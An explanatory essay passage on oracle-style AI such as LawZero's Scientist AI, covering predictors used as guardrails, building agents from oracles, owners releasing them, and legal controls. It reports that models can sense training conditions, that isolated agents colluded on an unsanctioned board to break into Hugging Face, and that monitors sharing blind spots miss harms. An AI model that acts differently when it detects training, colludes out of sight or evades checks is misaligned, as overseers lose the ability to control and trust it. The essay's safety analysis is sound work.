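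The data can include experiments that other people have run, though, such as the many randomised trials in medical journals. Humans are also usually right when they say that one thing caused another. The predictor can also help to choose new experiments, as Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. If both give a test an 80 per cent chance of a positive result, the result won't favour either theory. If one theory gives a different test a 90 per cent chance of a positive result and the other gives it 10 per cent, a positive result will raise the first theory's probability from 50 to 90 per cent. The predictor can supply these figures, a simple program can rank the tests, and people can run the best one.

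The objection is therefore mainly about speed. Scientists with a good predictor could still make discoveries, but an agent that ran thousands of experiments overnight might make them sooner.

Plans are a harder case, because if someone asks how to cure cancer, an effective answer might be to build a powerful agent and order it to do so. Scientist AI's predictor only estimates whether a proposed plan would work. Someone or something still has to propose the plans, and one that includes building an agent might be rated the most likely to work. The guardrail would then have to detect the danger, which it could do only if its definition of harm covered what the agent might later do.

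### Experiments so far

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. LawZero's *Research* page lists one, which doesn't test the predictor. Fornasiere, Bengio and others took existing language models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters and, while the models processed a particular sentence, either switched off some of their internal activity or added random noise to it. When the researchers asked which sentence they had targeted, all the models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. With examples, the models could also learn to distinguish switched-off activity from added noise.

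Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network in the same way during training. A model that can detect this might be able to tell that it is in training, whatever text it is given. The result weakens the argument about hidden planners, because it suggests one way a planner could know when to behave. It doesn't show that any model uses the signal this way.

A full test of Scientist AI would be expensive. The developers don't intend to start from an existing language model, since it would already have absorbed human goals, though they think a retrained one could provide useful evidence. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by April 2026, and a model as large as those of the leading companies would cost billions. In July, LawZero received computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia to train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September,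 Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for the project (LawZero, 2026). That should pay for experiments on rewriting sources and on the meaning of "X is true", which don't require a superintelligence.

### Building an agent from the predictor

Bengio told Wiblin that he had put too much emphasis on safe oracles when he presented the idea, because the world is demanding and building agents. A predictor can already serve as a guardrail for agents, since blocking a dangerous action only requires estimating the chance that it will cause harm. The next step in his research programme is to build an agent from the predictor itself.

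The method is to ask the predictor about actions. For each one, a program asks how likely it is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to meet a safety goal, then picks an action accordingly. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose a hospital's computer network has failed, and the scaffold considers three repairs:

| Action | Chance of success | Chance of serious harm |
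|---|---|---|
| Restart the servers | 60% | 0.01% |
| Install a patch | 90% | 0.1% |
| Switch off the firewall | 99% | 5% |

If the hospital accepts at most a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, the scaffold installs the patch. The system as a whole is an agent because it selects actions for their effects, even though the predictor hasn't preferred any outcome. The system's goals are at least written in code that people can read, unlike goals a network learns in training.

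The predictor's errors matter much more when a program uses it to search for the best action than when a person asks it questions. Suppose it wrongly rates one harmful action in 10,000 as safe. If the hospital's staff think of ten harmful repairs, the predictor will very probably catch them all. If a program goes through a million harmful actions, about 100 will be rated safe. The program may well choose one of those, because harmful shortcuts are often the most effective. This can happen even if the predictor has no hidden goal, since its errors could all be ordinary mistakes, which the safety bound doesn't cover.

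Bengio said that similar mathematics could give an agent the same kind of guarantee if developers changed how they trained the predictor. The July paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes them as a current research direction. *AI Safety* recommends adding other controls that are at least partly independent of the predictor. In the hospital, an engineer or a separate program might catch some of the 100 harmful actions the predictor missed, provided they didn't make the same mistakes.

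## Whether people would keep an oracle as an oracle

Even if engineers built a superintelligent oracle that answered honestly and had no goals of its own, people could still use its answers to harm others, or turn it into an agent. Bengio's research programme already includes plans to build an agent from its predictor, and many owners of an oracle would be less careful than he is.

### Power for the owners

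An oracle with no goals of its own would still make any goal its owners had much easier to achieve. A company could ask which rivals would sell cheaply, and a government could ask which critics might lead a revolt. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom point out in *Thinking inside the box* that the first group to have an oracle would gain a large advantage. Each group therefore has a reason to hurry and cut corners on safety.

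A firm with no rivals would probably run six more months of tests if they would lower the chance of its system causing a disaster from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. But if a rival is four months behind and won't run the tests, a firm that runs them loses its lead, and the world faces the rival's 10 per cent risk anyway. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, report a similar argument from the economist James Miller that the more developers there are, the more risks each will take, because each expects somebody else to take them first.

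*Thinking inside the box* also suggests ways to limit what the owners can ask. They might have to publish a list of questions in advance, or ask only those that win a nine-tenths vote. In a council of 100 members, any 11 could block a question, so a large majority couldn't ask how to rob everyone else. The 11 could also block a question that would help nearly everybody, such as how to replace the industry they work in. That drawback seems acceptable, because the council can't forget an answer but can ask a blocked question later.

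Publishing a list of questions for an oracle lets outsiders object before anyone knows the answers. This works better for medicine than for security, because a bank that asks how thieves could break into its computers can't safely publish the reply, and people may distrust a list whose answers stay secret.

Either rule also needs somebody other than the owners to enforce it. A company with sole control of the oracle could publish a list of respectable questions and secretly ask others. One remedy would be to divide the password among several independent groups, so that the oracle ran only when all of them took part.

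### A short program that makes an agent

Karnofsky's tool describes the best plan, while an agent carries it out. Anyone with free access to an oracle could add the missing step by writing a loop:

1. Give the oracle a goal and a record of everything done so far.
2. Ask, "What should be done next?"
3. Carry out the answer.
4. Add the result to the record and start again.

Suppose a shop owner connects this program to the shop's email and bank account and sets the goal of raising profits. The oracle recommends asking three suppliers for prices, so the program emails them, adds their replies to the record and asks the oracle again. The oracle only answers questions, but the shop now has an agent that pursues profit for as long as the program runs. Resetting the oracle after every answer makes no difference, because the record preserves what happened earlier.

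A program could ask an oracle for the most profitable next step and act on the answer without anyone reading it first. That step may be fraud, and an honest oracle would name it unless the question ruled fraud out.

People might even set up the loop on the oracle's advice. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal makes the best use of everything the asker has, including the AI. If someone asks how to run a shop well, the correct answer may be to let the oracle run it.

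The rules about questions would prevent this. Each question in the loop depends on the result of the previous step, so it couldn't be on a list published in advance, and no council could vote every few seconds. But owners who followed the rules would work far more slowly than a rival who ignored them.

### Why agents do better than advisers

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will replace tools with agents because agents are worth more money and are more intelligent.

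The economic reason is mostly speed. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else cannot make the process more than 1/*h* times faster. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose an oracle needs one minute to recommend a step and a manager needs 59 minutes to check it and carry it out. An oracle ten times faster would save less than a minute of that hour. A program that replaced the manager and acted at once would make the process sixty times faster.

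Human checks may also stop improving the results. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players won by choosing well among the moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their opponents made human errors, such as clicking on the wrong square. But chess has a fixed goal, whereas people who oversee an oracle's plans for a city also have to decide what the plans should achieve. They may remain useful for that decision long after they can no longer improve the plans.

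Genewein and colleagues accept that AI doesn't strictly need to be an agent to outperform people. They still expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous, because human feedback is slow and expensive and firms will want less of it.

This pressure is much stronger in some fields than in others. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that some missile defences give their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. But if a drug trial takes three years, skipping the hour a doctor spends reading the oracle's advice saves almost no time. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but thinks the pressure will always be there.

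The argument that agents are more intelligent is that they can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, began by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional strength to well beyond any human. Gwern adds a simple proof that agents can't be worse. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps.

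The proof assumes that the agent has already learned when not to act, and it leaves out the harm an agent might do while learning. AlphaGo is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it chose moves on a simulated board, which affected nothing outside the computer. Many of Gwern's other examples are also choices inside a computer, such as which parts of an image to study or which examples to train on. An oracle's designers could allow such choices without letting it act on the outside world, for example through a bank account. They would give up only what the oracle could learn from its own experiments in the world, and people could run some of those for it.

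Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Gwern cites as an opposing view, argues that despite agents' advantages, specialised tools will win economically. A hospital may well prefer an excellent program for reading scans to an agent that can do everything. But a superintelligent oracle is not a specialised tool, and its owner can turn it into an agent by writing a loop that asks it what to do and carries out the answers.

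### From chatbots to agents

Language models are a real example of this change. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a chatbot, which people consulted much as they would an oracle. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced "computer use", which lets its model Claude operate a computer, and in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* cites both as examples of increasingly agent-like systems.

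By 2026 such agents were common. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports that more than 770,000 AI agents registered on the platform Moltbook, though only about 90,700 were active during the first three weeks that researchers analysed. Genewein and colleagues say it is standard practice to give models tools and to use programs that run them as agents. One of the year's achievements they list is the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

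Agents can also work alone for longer. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the longest tasks that agents complete successfully half the time. The length of these tasks had been doubling about every seven months (a little over threefold growth per year), and more recently about every four months (eightfold growth per year).

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, says that companies are trying to build agents because agents make business sense and users want them. It adds that models tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective, so developers can't keep them as docile tools just by wanting to.

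The risks changed too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. A chatbot that can only print text for a person to read could not have done this by itself.

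Developers went from a popular chatbot to a model that could operate a computer in about two years. This record is strong evidence of what firms do when nothing stops them. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligent oracle, because the developers had never promised to keep their chatbots as chatbots and no law required them to. A superintelligence would also frighten people more than ChatGPT did, but it would be worth far more to anyone who put it to work.

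### When the owners open the box

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, complains that most discussion of confinement assumes developers who want to keep an AI in and an AI that wants to get out. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, gives five reasons why people might free one voluntarily:

- They expect to profit, or their competitors leave them little choice.
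- They are criminals or terrorists.
- They have ethical or philosophical reasons.
- They are confident that the AI is safe.
- They are desperate, for example because they are about to die anyway.

Better containment doesn't help with any of these, because the people who would release the AI are the ones who control the containment. De Garis's Cosmists might free an oracle on principle, and a government that was losing a war might do so out of desperation. Confidence is a particular problem with an oracle that really is safe, because after ten years of excellent answers its owners will find it hard to believe that letting a program act on them automatically could do much harm. But people read those answers first, so the ten years are little evidence of what happens when a program acts on thousands of answers a day.

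It also isn't enough for one owner to be careful. If ten organisations have oracles and each has a 5 per cent chance of turning its own into an agent in any year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, in the first year and more than 99 per cent over ten years. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. In practice, one firm's success with agents would push the others to follow, which gives some support to Sutton's claim that human control cannot last.

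An oracle could also take over decisions without anyone releasing it. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, so no manager will risk their job by going against it. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the real example of APACHE, a system that advises doctors. They cite a warning that as doctors come to trust such a system, they may routinely act on its recommendations and find it difficult to challenge them. Officials who follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame would have an even better excuse if they followed a superintelligence's advice.

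If the oracle has no goals, people who obey it won't be serving a hidden plan. But its mistakes would still go uncorrected, and people would gradually lose the skills they needed to notice them. Turning the oracle into an agent would then seem like a minor last step. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe robots that point out hostile snipers to soldiers. Once the soldiers always shoot where the robot points, their decision is a formality, and giving the robot a gun changes little.

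### Using a head start

Supporters of oracles can reply that an oracle only has to stay an oracle long enough to help people make agents safe. Karnofsky thought a tool AI might help enough with this to make earlier work on friendly AI unnecessary.

How long that takes matters a great deal. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* works through Karnofsky's scenario in which an imaginary company, Magma, believes it can build a transformative AI within a year. Magma then has between six months and two years to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy one. If an oracle could help Magma find a reliable way to train safe agents in nine months, a two-year lead would be ample, but with a six-month lead, a rival would release its agents three months before Magma found it.

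Magma would have to use its lead for safety research while its investors asked for products. It would also have to keep thieves from copying the oracle, since a stolen copy would end the lead at once. Then it would need to give the method to its rivals and persuade them to use it, even if it made their agents slower or more expensive. A government could help by guarding the oracle, paying for the research and making the method compulsory. It could compel adoption only within its own borders, so the method would have to be cheap enough for other countries to adopt willingly.

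Karnofsky also suggested that the first team with such a system could use it to become powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The team wouldn't need its rivals' cooperation, but it would have more power than any government has. Other countries might try to stop the team before it got that far. Miller suggests that a country losing the race might even start a nuclear war to do so, even if most of its own population would die.

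### Checking what agents do

Even after others had built agents, an oracle could serve as a guardrail for them, as Scientist AI's developers plan for their predictor.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. If an oracle checks the actions and catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones, it misses ten. But if it was trained on the same data as the agents and shares their blind spots, it might miss 300. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns firms that one AI may approve another's work when both are wrong for the same reason. It recommends that firms collect records of failures and near misses, and keep training people who can check the results.

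If the oracle also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless actions, the company would get almost 10,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would keep more than 100 people busy full time. Managers would be tempted to let another program decide which alarms to ignore, which would remove the human check again.

A warning is also useless if nobody has to act on it. According to Genewein and colleagues, the researchers who ran the simulated mathematics conference thought the agents that protested could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish it or alert the experimenters. A firm that used an oracle as a check would therefore have to let the oracle's warnings stop an agent automatically, and accept the lost business. Governments would probably have to require this of every firm, because careful firms would otherwise lose customers to the others.

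### Protection by law or treaty

A law could forbid people to turn an oracle into an agent, but it would be hard to write. Existing rules often apply to models that took more than a certain amount of computing to train. Such a limit doesn't separate oracles from agents, because the same model can be used as either. The law would have to cover what people connect the model to and how many of its answers a program may act on before a person has read them. It would also have to define adequate review, since an employee could approve 5,000 actions an hour without looking at them.

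Enforcement would be easier if only a few places could run the oracle. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Gwern's argument that progress in computer chips depends on a small number of expensive factories, which governments could regulate and nobody could build in secret. If a superintelligence needed a large data centre, inspectors could check which programs had access to it. This protection would weaken as computing became cheaper, or vanish if somebody published a copy of the oracle that could run on ordinary computers.

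One country's law would not bind other countries. Genewein and colleagues expect development to move to places with weaker rules, and think that military and economic competition favours whoever adopts powerful technology first. They consider consistent international rules hard to achieve and perhaps unrealistic. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who consider an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, are more hopeful because governments have successfully regulated many technologies internationally.

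An oracle could help enforce a treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman for machine inspectors that could look at everything in a country's laboratories but report only violations. A human inspector might carry military secrets home, while an oracle limited to answering "violation" or "no violation" could reveal very little else. Each country would have to show the machine everything and be sure that the other side had not trained it to lie, so they would probably need to build it together and both examine its training.

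*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises an objection to banning agents while tools keep improving. If people develop ever better planners and forecasters, the first agent to use them will be far more dangerous than one built today. Since researchers will probably build agents anyway, the post suggests it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that society meets weak agents first. The objection is serious if a ban is likely to fail suddenly. It is weaker if governments allow limited agents for ordinary work and keep only the most capable system as an oracle, because people would then gain experience with agents during the ban. Governments would still have to decide how capable the limited agents could be, and revise the limit as the oracle improved.
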